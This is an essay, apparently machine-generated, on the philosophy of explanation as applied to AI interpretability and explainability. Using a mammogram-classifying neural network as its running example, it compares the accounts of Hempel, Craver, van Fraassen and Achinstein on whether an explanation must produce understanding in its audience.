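# Interpretability and explainability: must an explanation produce understanding in its audience?

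## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability and explainability are properties that people want artificial intelligence systems to have. Both concern whether anyone can find out why a system produced its output. Researchers define the two words in conflicting ways, and part of the conflict goes back to an older dispute in the philosophy of science. That dispute is about what an explanation is, and in particular whether something can explain an event if the people who asked still don't understand it.

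The main example in *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) connects the two disputes. It is a neural network, built by researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density, from fatty to dense. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The researchers trained the network on 41,479 images, and in clinical use its output matched the experts' classification 90 percent of the time.

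A neural network is a long calculation made up of nodes, arranged in layers, and connections (or edges) that carry numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how much the incoming signal counts. Each node multiplies every incoming number by its connection's weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Suppose a node receives 0.5 and 0.2 over connections with weights 2 and −1. The sum is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and if the function is the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero, 0.8 goes on to the next layer. The mammogram network has eighteen layers. The first receives numbers representing the image, the last produces a number for each density class, and the class with the highest number is the output. A training program adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs mostly agree with the labels on the example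 images.

Suppose a doctor asks why the network classed one patient's image as dense, and an engineer hands her a printout of every weight, pixel value, multiplication and addition, along with the four final numbers, the largest of which is the one for "dense". The printout is accurate and complete, and the doctor can check any line. But the network performs far more than a million multiplications, and checking just a million at one per second would take her eleven and a half days without a break. Even after checking every line, she still could not say what about this image made the network class it as dense. Has the engineer explained the output to her?

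Erasmus and colleagues answer that a list of this kind is an explanation, regardless of who can follow it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe a researcher who has all the weights and can inspect any part of the computation, yet neither feels able to grasp how the processing works nor knows anyone who does. They attribute this difficulty more to the lack of a compact description than to length. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a Go position, and a network that plays Go well is complicated because the game is. The two papers do not contradict each other, since one is about explanation and the other about understanding. Philosophers dispute whether there can be an explanation without understanding.

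### An act, a product and something in the world

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. In the doctor's case, the explanandum is that the network classed this image as dense, and the explanans consists of the weights, the pixel values and the rule that the highest number wins. The audience is the doctor, with her knowledge, interests and abilities. A different question about the same network has a different explanandum. If she had asked why the network is right so often, the engineer would have had to talk about the training images.

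The verb "explain" causes more trouble, because quite different things can be its subject. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, separates its uses with an example from neuroscience, the action potential, which is the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. A lecturer named Jon explains the action potential to a class. This is explaining as an act, with a speaker and an audience. The equations on his blackboard also explain the action potential, and here the explanation is a product, something Jon could leave behind when he goes home. Craver's term for such products is explanatory texts, and he includes diagrams, graphs and films among them. Then there is the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane, which explains the action potential in the sense of bringing it about, and would do so if no one had ever studied nerves. Craver calls this last use ontic.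 It treats an explanation as something in the world. (He adds a fourth use, for the representation in Jon's head, but grants that English speakers would usually call that understanding.)

Craver distinguishes these senses of "explanation" by joining their subjects in one sentence. "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" sounds wrong because Jon describes the action potential to others, while the ions produce it. In the doctor's case, the act is the engineer answering her, the product is the printout, and the explanation in the world is whatever in the running computer caused the output. A philosopher who says that explanations exist whether or not anyone grasps them may mean only explanations in the world, in which case the claim does not cover printouts.

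An act of explaining can fail because the account is false or because the audience doesn't understand it. Jon might clearly teach his class that black holes inside the cell cause the action potential, and the students would understand this false account. Or he might give an accurate lecture that presupposes chemistry the students never learned, and leave them lost. Like that lecture, the engineer's printout is accurate but doesn't produce understanding in its audience.

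AI also has a counterpart to the clear but inaccurate explanation. A surrogate model is a simpler model that approximates a complex one and that people examine in its place. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* illustrates the method with car insurance. An insurer trains a complicated model to set prices, runs new data through it and records the predictions. It then trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce those predictions rather than real-world outcomes. A good surrogate may match the predictions closely but reach them by quite different steps, so anyone who reads it as a description of the original calculation will be misled. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt says it is confusing to call the surrogate itself an explanation, as many researchers do. He treats it as a tool from which people can derive explanatory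 statements about the original.

### Four models of explanation

What makes a text explanatory, as opposed to merely accurate? A field guide describes a bird correctly without explaining anything about it. The modern debate began in 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). On this model an explanation is an argument with true premises, at least one of them a law of nature that the argument cannot do without, and the explanandum follows from the premises by logic:

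- conditions: C₁, C₂, … Cₙ
- laws: L₁, L₂, … Lₘ
- therefore: E, the explanandum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of an astronomer who can deduce the position of Mars on a future date from Newton's laws and the masses, present positions and velocities of Mars and the sun.

Many laws are only statistical, and for these Hempel added the inductive-statistical model, in which the premises make the explanandum highly probable without guaranteeing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives the example of a man whose brain went without oxygen for five minutes. Almost everyone to whom this happens suffers brain damage, and so the man has brain damage. Unlike a deduction, such an explanation can be weakened by new information even when all its premises remain true. If the man spent those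 five minutes at the bottom of a very cold lake, brain damage is less probable.

Wesley Salmon thought both of Hempel's models neglected causes. On his causal-mechanical model, we explain an event by tracing the continuous processes that led up to it and the interactions in which those processes changed one another. When two billiard balls collide, the collision is an interaction, and the path of each ball is a causal process because a scratch on the ball would travel with it.

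The new mechanist model of explanation developed from the 1990s on, with a focus on biology. Its defenders explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts that produce it, what those parts do, and how they are organised. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the greenhouse effect as an example. Visible and ultraviolet light from the sun passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth. The warmed Earth gives off infrared radiation, which gases in the atmosphere absorb, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out.

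Each of the four has well-known counterexamples, such as the flagpole whose height one can deduce from the length of its shadow. None of them, as stated, mentions an audience. Hempel did connect his model with understanding, but in a thin sense. For him, a deduction from laws lets us understand why an event happened by showing that it was to be expected. The printout passes this test, because "dense" was the only possible output given those weights and pixels.

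Another complaint against the printout does not depend on the doctor's abilities. Suppose someone could trace every one of the 6 × 10²³ molecules in a container of gas as it expands and settles at a new pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this account would still omit a fact that seems explanatory, which is that a great many other sets of molecular paths would have ended at the same pressure. Similarly, the printout covers one image and does not state which changes to the image would have altered its class and which would not. The weights determine the answer, and an engineer can test any altered image by running it, but the printout does not state the answer. So some of the dissatisfaction with weight lists may come from missing information, and even a philosopher who wants no audience in the theory of explanation can share it.

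### Three claims about understanding

The philosopher Potochnik, in *Eight Other Questions about Explanation*, asks whether an explanation can succeed without producing understanding, or without even having the potential to produce it. She notes that philosophers seldom ask the question in that form. People who say that explanation requires understanding may mean any of three claims, and each implies something different about the printout.

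| Claim | Content | The printout, for a doctor who cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive claim | Nothing is an explanation unless it gives, or can give, understanding to an audience | No explanation for her |
| Success claim | Something can be an explanation without giving understanding, but then it fails as one | An explanation that has failed |
| Quality claim | Giving understanding only makes an explanation better | A successful explanation, though a poor one |

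The differences between these claims can have practical consequences. Suppose a hospital requires an explanation with every automated classification. If the constitutive claim is true, the engineer who supplies the printout has broken the rule. If only the quality claim is true, he has complied, and the doctor's complaint is about how good the explanation is. Under the success claim, whether he has complied depends on whether the rule requires just an explanation or one that succeeds. One could also reject all three claims and hold that an audience's understanding has no bearing even on how good an explanation is.

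Each claim is also ambiguous about the link between explanation and understanding. An explanation might have to produce understanding in its audience, be able to produce it, or be intended by its author to produce it. In another of Craver's examples, Jon gives a well-organised lecture, pitched at the right level, to students who are thinking about their plans for the evening. He means them to understand, and the lecture could have made them understand, but they do not. It would be harsh to say that Jon explained nothing, so requiring actual understanding seems too strong, at least as a condition for being an explanation at all. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, takes the second option when she writes that explanations "must be able to create human understanding".

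Saying that an explanation must be able to produce understanding still requires specifying an audience. Jon's too-difficult lecture could produce understanding in a room of biochemists, but it is unclear whether the printout could produce it in anyone. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may never understand a trained network and that some superhuman intelligence might. If any conceivable reader will do, the constitutive claim excludes almost no true and complete text. If the reader must be the person who asked, the same printout can be an explanation for one person and not for another. Potochnik's word "human" rules out the superhuman reader but leaves open which humans count.

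Whether an explanation is meant to produce understanding depends on its author's intention. The engineer may have sent the printout to help or to evade the question with a mass of paper, and the text would be the same either way.

### What AI researchers mean by the two words

AI research inherited all these ambiguities and added others. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and researchers considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) sketch a difference between the words in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* but say they will ignore it, as others commonly do. By contrast, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) sets out separate tools and trade-offs for the two.

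Papers that distinguish interpretability from explainability do so in different ways. Three of them define both terms: *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019); *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a survey of surveys by Saeed and Omlin (2021); and *GFGE*, which presents a framework by Zhong (2026).

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
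|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far a model makes sense to a human observer; a passive characteristic of the model | The details and reasons a model gives, for a certain audience, to make its functioning clear or easy to understand |
| Saeed and Omlin | How far the insights provided make sense in the light of the audience's knowledge | Providing insights to a particular audience to meet a need |
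| Zhong | How far an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from an event, representation, model or account | Being able to put together and pass on an account "intended to make an event or outcome understandable" |

In the first row, interpretability is a property of the model; in the second, of the insights people receive about the model; and in the third, of anything an observer might try to make sense of. The survey behind the first row is inconsistent, since a glossary in it also defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", which is close to what the survey says about explainability.

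Definitions of explainability differ in how they link it to understanding. Zhong's definition uses the word "intended", so an honest attempt still counts if the recipient doesn't understand it, and he explicitly says that conveying an account does not guarantee that anyone will make sense of it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write "to make its functioning clear", which could describe an aim or a result. They seem to mean a result, because they add that whether an explanation has made anything clear depends completely on the audience. Saeed and Omlin treat whether the insights make sense as a matter of interpretability rather than explainability.

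Researchers also disagree about which property comes first. Zhong finds that some authors think a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, while others think explainable models are interpretable by default but interpretable models are not always explainable. Erasmus and colleagues take a third view. They call a network explainable if an explanation of it exists, so the doctor's network was explainable before she asked. They call it interpretable if that explanation can be turned into a more understandable one.

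## Van Fraassen's account of explanations as answers to why-questions

Erasmus and colleagues hold that the doctor's network was explainable before she asked about it, which implies that an explanation can exist without anyone asking a question. Bas van Fraassen denies this in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that information is an answer only in relation to a question, just as a woman is a daughter only in relation to her parents. He imagines an omniscient being with no particular interests. It would know enough to answer any question, but no question would ever arise for it, so in his view it would not have explanations in the sense that people do. By the same reasoning, a printout of weights in the engineer's drawer is only information until it answers a question somebody has.

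Van Fraassen had a further reason for wanting such a theory. He is an empiricist who thinks science aims at theories that fit everything observable, a property he calls empirical adequacy. He also thinks one can accept a theory without believing what it says about unobservable things. Some scientific realists, who oppose this view, argue that a theory's power to explain is extra evidence of its truth. He replies that a scientist who explains something gives the same kind of information as one who describes it. In his view, the information is explanatory because of how it bears on a question, and the question depends on the people asking.

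### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Van Fraassen borrows the case of a fatal road accident from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes and a civic planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen thinks that in one sense these answers cannot be combined into a full explanation, because the planner and the carriage-builder each hold fixed what the other varies. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and points out that the accident need not have happened on a clearer road, while the carriage-builder takes the road as given and points out that it need not have happened with better brakes.

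Besides a subject, a why-question needs a relevance relation, which settles what kind of fact the questioner will count as a reason. The same words, "Why does the blood circulate through the body?", can be used to ask for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues).

The words of a why-question also leave open what the questioner is comparing the event with. Van Fraassen credits this observation to unpublished work from 1974 and illustrates it with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The thesis chapter *Explanation's Many Contrasts* adds a comparison with Satan to this example.

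| What the questioner means | Alternative in view | A suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did *Adam* eat the apple? | Satan ate it | Eve offered it to Adam |
| Why did Adam eat the *apple*? | He ate a pear | Eve offered him an apple |
| Why did Adam *eat* the apple? | He gave it back untouched | He was hungry |

"He was hungry" does not answer the second question, because a pear would also have satisfied his hunger. The alternatives, together with what actually happened, form the contrast class. Usually nobody states it, because everyone in the conversation knows what it is.

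Van Fraassen then identifies a why-question with three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the statement the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of statements that includes P. R is the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that every other statement in X is false, that A is true, and that A is a reason. For van Fraassen, the word "because" signals only that A bears the relation R to P and X, although many philosophers expected it to involve causes, laws of nature or some kind of necessity.

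Van Fraassen gives the example of being asked why he got up at seven. He might answer "because I was woken up by the clatter the milkman made", which is a fair answer if the questioner wants to know what led up to his getting out of bed. If the questioner wants a motive, van Fraassen would say that he had no reason, really, and that he got up from force of habit after the noise woke him. He mentions the milkman in both answers but uses "because" only in the first.

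A why-question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply. It presupposes that the topic is true, that no other statement in the contrast class is true, and that at least one true statement bears the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class. The second presupposition of "Why did Adam rather than Eve eat the apple?" is false in Genesis, where Eve ate it too.

People do not always know whether these conditions hold, so van Fraassen distinguishes between whether a question's presuppositions are true and whether the question arises. Let K be the theories and facts that the people in the conversation accept. A question arises for them if K implies that the topic is true and its alternatives are false, and K does not imply that every possible relevant answer is false. Suppose a uranium atom decays and someone asks why it decayed at that moment rather than later. According to atomic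 physics, nothing determines the moment, so people who accept atomic physics should reject the question instead of looking for an answer. They can still explain why the atom decayed at all by describing its structure.

### How good is an answer?

A direct answer may still be a bad one. Van Fraassen grades an answer of the form "because A" by how probable A is, by how far A favours the topic over its alternatives, and by how A compares with other answers to the same question. He says he is less confident in this part of the theory than in the rest.

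Favouring depends on probabilities. Suppose the question is why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear or a fig. Everyone in the conversation already knows that he ate the apple, so the probability that he did, given all they know, is 1, and no answer could raise it. The calculation must therefore leave that knowledge out and use only general theories and some of the other facts. Van Fraassen admits that he can say little about how to choose them, and says context settles this choice too. Suppose that on this reduced information the probabilities are those in the middle column, and that adding "Eve offered him an apple" changes them to those in the right column.

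| Alternative | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pear | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fig | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Before the answer, the apple was the least likely fruit, with odds of 2 to 5 against the pear and 2 to 3 against the fig. Afterwards, the odds are 5 to 3 and 5 to 2 in its favour. The answer clearly favours the topic, although it does not make the apple certain, or even more likely than not. An answer that implied the topic and ruled out every alternative would be rated highest.

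An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. Van Fraassen gives an example with a thousand alternatives. Before the answer, the topic and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, and the remaining 990 share 0.01. After the answer, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and each of its 999 rivals has about 0.0009. The topic was tied with nine rivals and is now about ninety-nine times as likely as any of them.

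This helps with a case that is a problem for Hempel's inductive-statistical model, which requires an explanation to make the explanandum highly probable. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, the doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis, even though the disease was still improbable. If someone asks the same question after remarking that every member of the son's country club has untreated syphilis, the doctor has no answer. The contrast class has changed from the brothers to the club members, and the syphilis no longer favours him over the others.

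Sometimes one answer makes another irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Taken alone, "Janet is a woman" seems to favour "Janet was not admitted". Once we know that Janet applied in history, learning that she is a woman does not change the probability that the university turned her down, so "She applied in history" is the better answer to why she was not admitted.

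### The flagpole and the tower

A flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, the shadow and the ray that joins their ends form a right-angled triangle, and the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is 100/75, which puts the sun at about 53 degrees. Given the angle and the height, one can deduce the length of the shadow:

shadow = height ÷ tan(angle) = 100 ÷ 1.333 = 75 feet

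Given the angle and the shadow, one can just as well deduce the height:

height = shadow × tan(angle) = 75 × 1.333 = 100 feet

Both deductions have true premises and need a law to reach their conclusions, so both satisfy the deductive-nomological model. Yet the height of the pole explains the length of its shadow, while nobody would say that the pole is 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long. At most, somebody could use the shadow to find out the height.

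The asymmetry is usually explained by the fact that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Van Fraassen instead attributes it to the relevance relation, which depends on context. People who ask about flagpoles normally want to know how something came about, and a shadow is not part of how a pole came about. He draws the testable consequence that a change of context should sometimes reverse the asymmetry.

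Van Fraassen tells a story to show such a reversal. A guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow is spoiling tea on the terrace, and asks why the shadow has to be so long. His host, the Chevalier, says that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 that year, so he made it 175 feet high. Together with the sun and the laws of optics, that height determines the length of the shadow. That night, a housemaid tells the guest that the Chevalier had murdered a maid he loved and built the tower where he killed her. He vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love, and "that is why the tower had to be so high".

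On the housemaid's account, the shadow explains the tower's height. Cani reports in *The Pragmatics of explanation* (2016) that Philip Kitcher objected in 1989 that the Chevalier's intention explains the height. Van Fraassen says much the same when he introduces the story, describing the relevant factor as a person's desires. Cani defends van Fraassen but concedes that he reinterpreted the problem rather than solving it as it arises for the deductive-nomological model.

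I think Kitcher is right about the story, and a small change to it supports him. Suppose the Chevalier's builder had made a mistake in his trigonometry, so that the shadow always stopped a yard short of the terrace. The vow would still explain the tower's height, although the shadow the Chevalier wanted never existed. So the actual shadow does not explain the height. The story does show that a change of interest can change which facts belong in the answer, but not that it could turn the second flagpole deduction into an explanation.

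### Can any truth explain any other?

Kitcher had already made a broader attack with Wesley Salmon, who developed the causal-mechanical model. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), they argue that nothing in van Fraassen's theory limits what can serve as a relevance relation. Kitcher later formalized the argument, and Cani quotes that version. Applied to the doctor's network, it runs as follows.

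1. Take any two truths. Let A be "Mars has two moons" and B "the network classed this image as dense".
2. Let the contrast class X contain just B and its denial.
3. Let R be the relation that A bears to B and X, and that nothing else bears to anything. The formal definition of a why-question does not exclude such a relation.
4. The people in the conversation accept B, and nothing they accept implies that A is false. So the question ⟨B, X, R⟩ arises for them.
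5. Only A bears R to B and X, so the question has one direct answer, which is that the network classed the image as dense because Mars has two moons.

This answer would rate poorly by van Fraassen's criteria, because the moons of Mars do not change the probabilities. But it is still an explanation, and it has no competitors.

Kitcher and Salmon also offer a less artificial case. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would count as relevant, and the date of his death might even follow from it by astrological theory. They say the right response in the twentieth century is to reject the question, because astral influence is not a real relevance relation. Van Fraassen must therefore either limit which relations count as relevant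 or accept that any truth could count as explaining any other. But if the limits are objective, he has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observable facts, which is what he set out to deny.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that the limit was already in van Fraassen's book, and credit the point to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first determines which factors are candidates, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Since no accepted theory links the planets to the date of Kennedy's death, van Fraassen can reject the question as his critics do.

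The quotation is accurate, but the book is less consistent than the reply suggests. The quoted sentence comes from van Fraassen's discussion of earlier theories of causation, and he does not repeat the limit when he defines the relevance relation. There he considers a metal conductor that warped in a power station, and says that a request for the events leading up to the warping would allow even "spells cast by witches" as relevant, because the evaluation of answers comes later. Under the rule that Lloyd and Anderson quote, engineers could not count a spell as relevant. This is easy to repair by adding to the definition that R may select only from factors that the accepted theories count as relevant. That excludes the moons of Mars as well as the planets, so the reply works against the charge that anything goes.

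The new rule is a weaker answer to the other half of the dilemma. If, according to physics, the height of a flagpole is relevant to its shadow but not the reverse, the asymmetry comes from physics and has little to do with context. If physics makes each relevant to the other, the rule still allows someone to explain the pole's height by its shadow.

Lloyd and Anderson answer the demand for objectivity by asking what difference it would make to anyone's practice. Salmon had hoped to supply the missing objectivity with Peter Railton's notion of an ideal explanatory text, an imagined complete account of everything objectively relevant to an event. But nobody can consult such a text. Suppose one person in a study develops lung cancer and a researcher asks whether smoking history explains it. The researcher's colleagues, whether or not they believe in ideal texts, can consult only the medical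 theories they accept. Those who accept a theory linking smoking to cancer will answer the question, those who justifiably hold a rival theory may reject the question, and those with no scientific grounds either way should admit that they don't know.

This makes relevance depend on what a community accepts, so people with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not reject the question about Kennedy. Salmon would say that a community of astrologers only believes it has an explanation. Van Fraassen can accept the dependence on a community because he rejects factivity, the requirement that what an explanation says be true, for claims that a theory explains a fact. He says that Newton's theory explains the tides even though it is incorrect. Anyone who thinks false theories explain nothing will find this reply too permissive.

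### Does context decide whether "because" is true?

Even with a limit on relevance, context might determine whether an explanation is true, or only whether it is worth giving. Carroll (2020), in *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?*, separates two theses that van Fraassen and others have defended in part. Under the Relevance Thesis, the truth of an explanation sentence depends on a relevance relation that context selects, and under the Contrastivity Thesis, it depends on a contrast that context determines. Carroll calls the combination enticing but argues that both theses are mistaken.

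A defender of the Relevance Thesis can hold that "I got up because the milkman woke me" is true when the questioner wants the events that led to the speaker's getting up, and not true when the questioner wants a motive. Alternatively, the sentence is true in both conversations but unhelpful in the second. Ordinary reactions give this alternative some support, since a person who wanted a motive would more naturally reply "that's not what I meant" than "that's false". *A Communication-First Account of Explanation (2025)* proposes a related view, in which "because" conveys little more than dependence and the rest of what an explanation conveys comes from the dynamics of conversation.

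Contrast is harder to treat this way, because "Adam ate the apple rather than the pear because he was hungry" sounds false. But the contrast in that sentence is explicit, so the example does not show that an unspoken contrast can change whether a sentence is true. If Carroll is right, van Fraassen's three-part question is still a useful description of what people ask for, but it does not account for what makes their explanations true.

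### What van Fraassen requires of the audience

Van Fraassen's text does not support the view that an explanation must give its audience understanding, although writers often cite him for it. The audience matters in his theory because "explains" is a context-dependent word, and because the background K depends on who is asking and who is listening. Their interests determine the contrast class and the relevance relation. But an answer can be a direct answer even if nobody grasps it, and comprehension is not among his criteria for evaluating answers.

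The word "understanding" appears near the end of van Fraassen's chapter, in an argument that he attributes to other philosophers and then rejects. The argument is that science seeks understanding and therefore something beyond empirical adequacy. Elsewhere he says that the question of why a substance has its atomic structure does not arise in atomic physics, except in a "trivial sense", when the person asking needs someone to explain what the words mean. A theorist who made understanding a condition of explanation would be unlikely to call that need trivial.

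Two passages suggest that an explanation must produce understanding. Van Fraassen writes that listing the important factors can remove puzzlement about how an event could have come about, but he presents this as an effect of explaining. He also describes explanation as a use of science to satisfy our desires, but he says these desires are always for descriptive information, and a person can receive exactly the information she asked for and be unable to follow it.

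Van Fraassen's account is therefore pragmatic, but it does not include the constitutive claim, the success claim or the quality claim. The audience's knowledge and interests help determine what the question is, but their abilities play no part. Potochnik requires more of explanations, saying that they must be able to create human understanding.

Suppose the doctor asks why the network classed the image as dense rather than as one of the other three classes, and counts any fact about the calculation as relevant. The printout implies that the output was "dense" and rules out the alternatives, so on van Fraassen's criteria it favours that output over the others as strongly as an answer can, even if she can't follow a line of it. Now suppose she asks which features of the breast tissue led to the result. The printout lists pixel values, weights and sums but no features of the tissue, so it is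 not a direct answer to that question, even for a reader who could follow every line. She might also ask for a reason she can follow, and one could try to write that demand into the relevance relation. Her understanding would then matter because she had asked for it, and an engineer asking about the same output could leave the demand out.

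## Achinstein's account of explaining as an act meant to produce understanding

Unlike van Fraassen, the American philosopher of science Peter Achinstein holds that every explainer aims to produce understanding. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), he begins with the act of explaining and treats an explanation as the product of that act.

He classes explaining as an illocutionary act, J. L. Austin's term for something people do in saying something, such as warning or promising. An actor who says "I'll pay you back on Friday" on stage has promised nothing, because he did not speak with the intention that promising requires. Explaining requires an intention too. Suppose someone asks why Nero fiddled. On Achinstein's account, a speaker explains this by uttering some words only if:

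1. she intends her words to make it understandable why Nero fiddled;
2. she intends to do this by giving the audience the knowledge that what she says is a correct answer to the question;
3. she believes that it is a correct answer.

The question could also be about who, what, when or how, since Achinstein does not think that all explanations answer why-questions.

The first condition excludes accidental successes. Douven (2011), in *Peter Achinstein*, notes that on this theory someone who did not intend to make something understandable has not explained it, even if listeners now understand it. A mechanic who mutters to herself about a worn belt has not explained the squeal to a customer who overhears her. The third condition excludes someone who invents a story to mislead. It allows honest error, so if Craver's lecturer Jon believes that black holes cause the action potential, he is still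 explaining the action potential to his class, though incorrectly.

### Understanding as knowledge of an answer

Achinstein defines understanding separately from explanation, because these conditions would be uninformative if "understanding" just meant what an explanation gives people. On his account, a person understands why Nero fiddled if and only if there is a proposition that she knows to be a correct answer to that question, and the proposition is what he calls a complete content-giving one. His example of such a proposition is "The reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy".

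The demand for content excludes empty answers such as "Mr Pheeper died because Mr Pheeper ceased to live". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Achinstein would also exclude "186,000 miles per second" as an explanation of the speed of light, because the number is too large to mean anything without a comparison. Saying that light could go round the Earth seven and a half times in a second would be more informative. The encyclopedia calls the notion of content too vague, and this example supports the complaint. A physicist can make good use of the number alone, so whether an answer has content seems to depend on who hears it, but the definition of understanding does not include this difference between listeners.

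Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, objects that Achinstein's definition begs the question because it takes the correctness of an answer for granted. It doesn't specify what relation must hold between Nero's happiness and his fiddling for "he was happy" to be a correct answer, when "Caesar died on the Ides of March" is not. Hempel at least tries to specify the relation, by requiring a deduction from a law.

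Achinstein doesn't supply a general formula because he argues that no model of explanation can meet two requirements that he thinks model builders share. The first is that no statements about particular events in the explanans should by themselves entail the explanandum. The second is that once we know the explanans is true, logic alone should settle whether it explains the explanandum. Suppose a man eats a pound of arsenic, and it is a law that anyone who does so dies within a day. He does die within a day, but because a bus hits him. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, yet the arsenic does not explain his death, and only an investigation can show this. Adding the premise "the arsenic killed him" would violate the first requirement, since that statement about a particular event entails the death on its own, and in this case the premise is false. Salmon agrees that no model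 can meet both requirements, but he still wants an account of the objective relations that make answers correct, which Achinstein's theory doesn't provide.

The printout raises another problem. Suppose the doctor knows that it correctly answers her question only because the engineer, whom she trusts, told her so. Does she then understand why the network classed the image as dense? Achinstein could reply that she knows only that the document contains a correct answer, and does not know of that answer that it is correct. But even a reader who had checked every line might not see how the lines fit together. Gaszczyk similarly argues in *Helping others to understand* that a student could learn a hundred truths about evolution without understanding it, because understanding requires grasping the connections between them. Achinstein's definition of understanding needs some such requirement to match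 what people usually mean by the word.

### The same words in different acts

John feels ill this morning. His doctor says "He drank too much last night" to explain why. His wife uses the same sentence to criticise him, and a friend uses it to excuse his bad temper. If an explanation were just a sentence or the proposition it expresses, the wife and the friend would have given the same explanation as the doctor, even though neither was explaining anything.

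Achinstein's solution is to identify an explanation with an ordered pair, a proposition together with a type of act:

(He drank too much last night; explaining why John feels ill)

The wife's product has the same first member but a different second one, such as "criticising John". Garzón Rodríguez, in *Peter Achinstein y el carácter pragmático de la explicación*, stresses that the second member is a type of act and not a particular performance. An explanation of the tides pairs the statement that they occur because of the moon's gravity with a type of act, explaining why they occur, whether or not anyone is performing it.

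This makes Achinstein's view closer to that of Erasmus and colleagues than it first appears. If the printout states an answer of the right kind, the pair exists even while the printout is still in the engineer's drawer. But Achinstein denies that one could say what makes the pair an explanation without mentioning the act of explaining.

### Instructions for a child and an electrician

Achinstein separates correct explanations from good ones. An explanation is correct if the proposition in it is true. To judge whether it is also good, he asks whether it follows instructions that suit the audience. An instruction might be to cite a law of nature, give a cause or describe what happens at the microscopic level.

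Suppose two electric heaters trip a circuit breaker and the power in a room goes off. Each heater uses 3,000 watts at 230 volts, so together they draw about 26 amps through a breaker rated at 16. A six-year-old and an electrician both ask what happened. The explainer decides to tell the child only about things she can see or use, and to give the electrician the load and the breaker's rating. Both choices are instructions in Achinstein's sense, and both meet his four conditions for appropriate instructions.

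| Condition | The child | The electrician |
|---|---|---|
| The audience does not yet understand the event in this way | She does not know that the heaters had anything to do with it | He does not know the load or the rating |
| An answer that follows the instructions would enable the audience to understand it in this way | "The heaters used too much electricity, so a safety switch turned it off" | "Two 3-kilowatt heaters drew 26 amps through a 16-amp breaker" |
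| The audience is interested in understanding it in this way | She wants to know why the room went dark | He wants to know whether the wiring is faulty |
| Understanding it in this way would be valuable to the audience | She need not be frightened and can help to prevent it | He can move a heater to another circuit instead of searching for a fault |

Both answers are true, so both explanations are correct. But the electrician's answer would be a poor one to give the child, because it would not enable her to understand anything in terms of amps. The child's answer would be a poor one to give an electrician who had already guessed that the heaters overloaded the circuit.

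Instructions are also appropriate if the explainer could reasonably believe that the four conditions hold. If a teacher has good grounds for thinking that her class knows what an amp is, her choice of instructions is still appropriate even if the students have forgotten. Achinstein uses historical cases to argue that no single set of instructions suits all of science, so a rule such as "always cite a law" cannot be a general test of how good a scientific explanation is.

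### An aim and not a result

Achinstein's definition requires the explainer to intend to produce understanding, but it does not require the audience to understand. Jon was explaining the action potential even to the students who were thinking about their evening. The engineer who sends the printout hoping it will make the result understandable is also explaining. If he sends it to deflect the doctor's question, he is not explaining, even if she works through it and understands.

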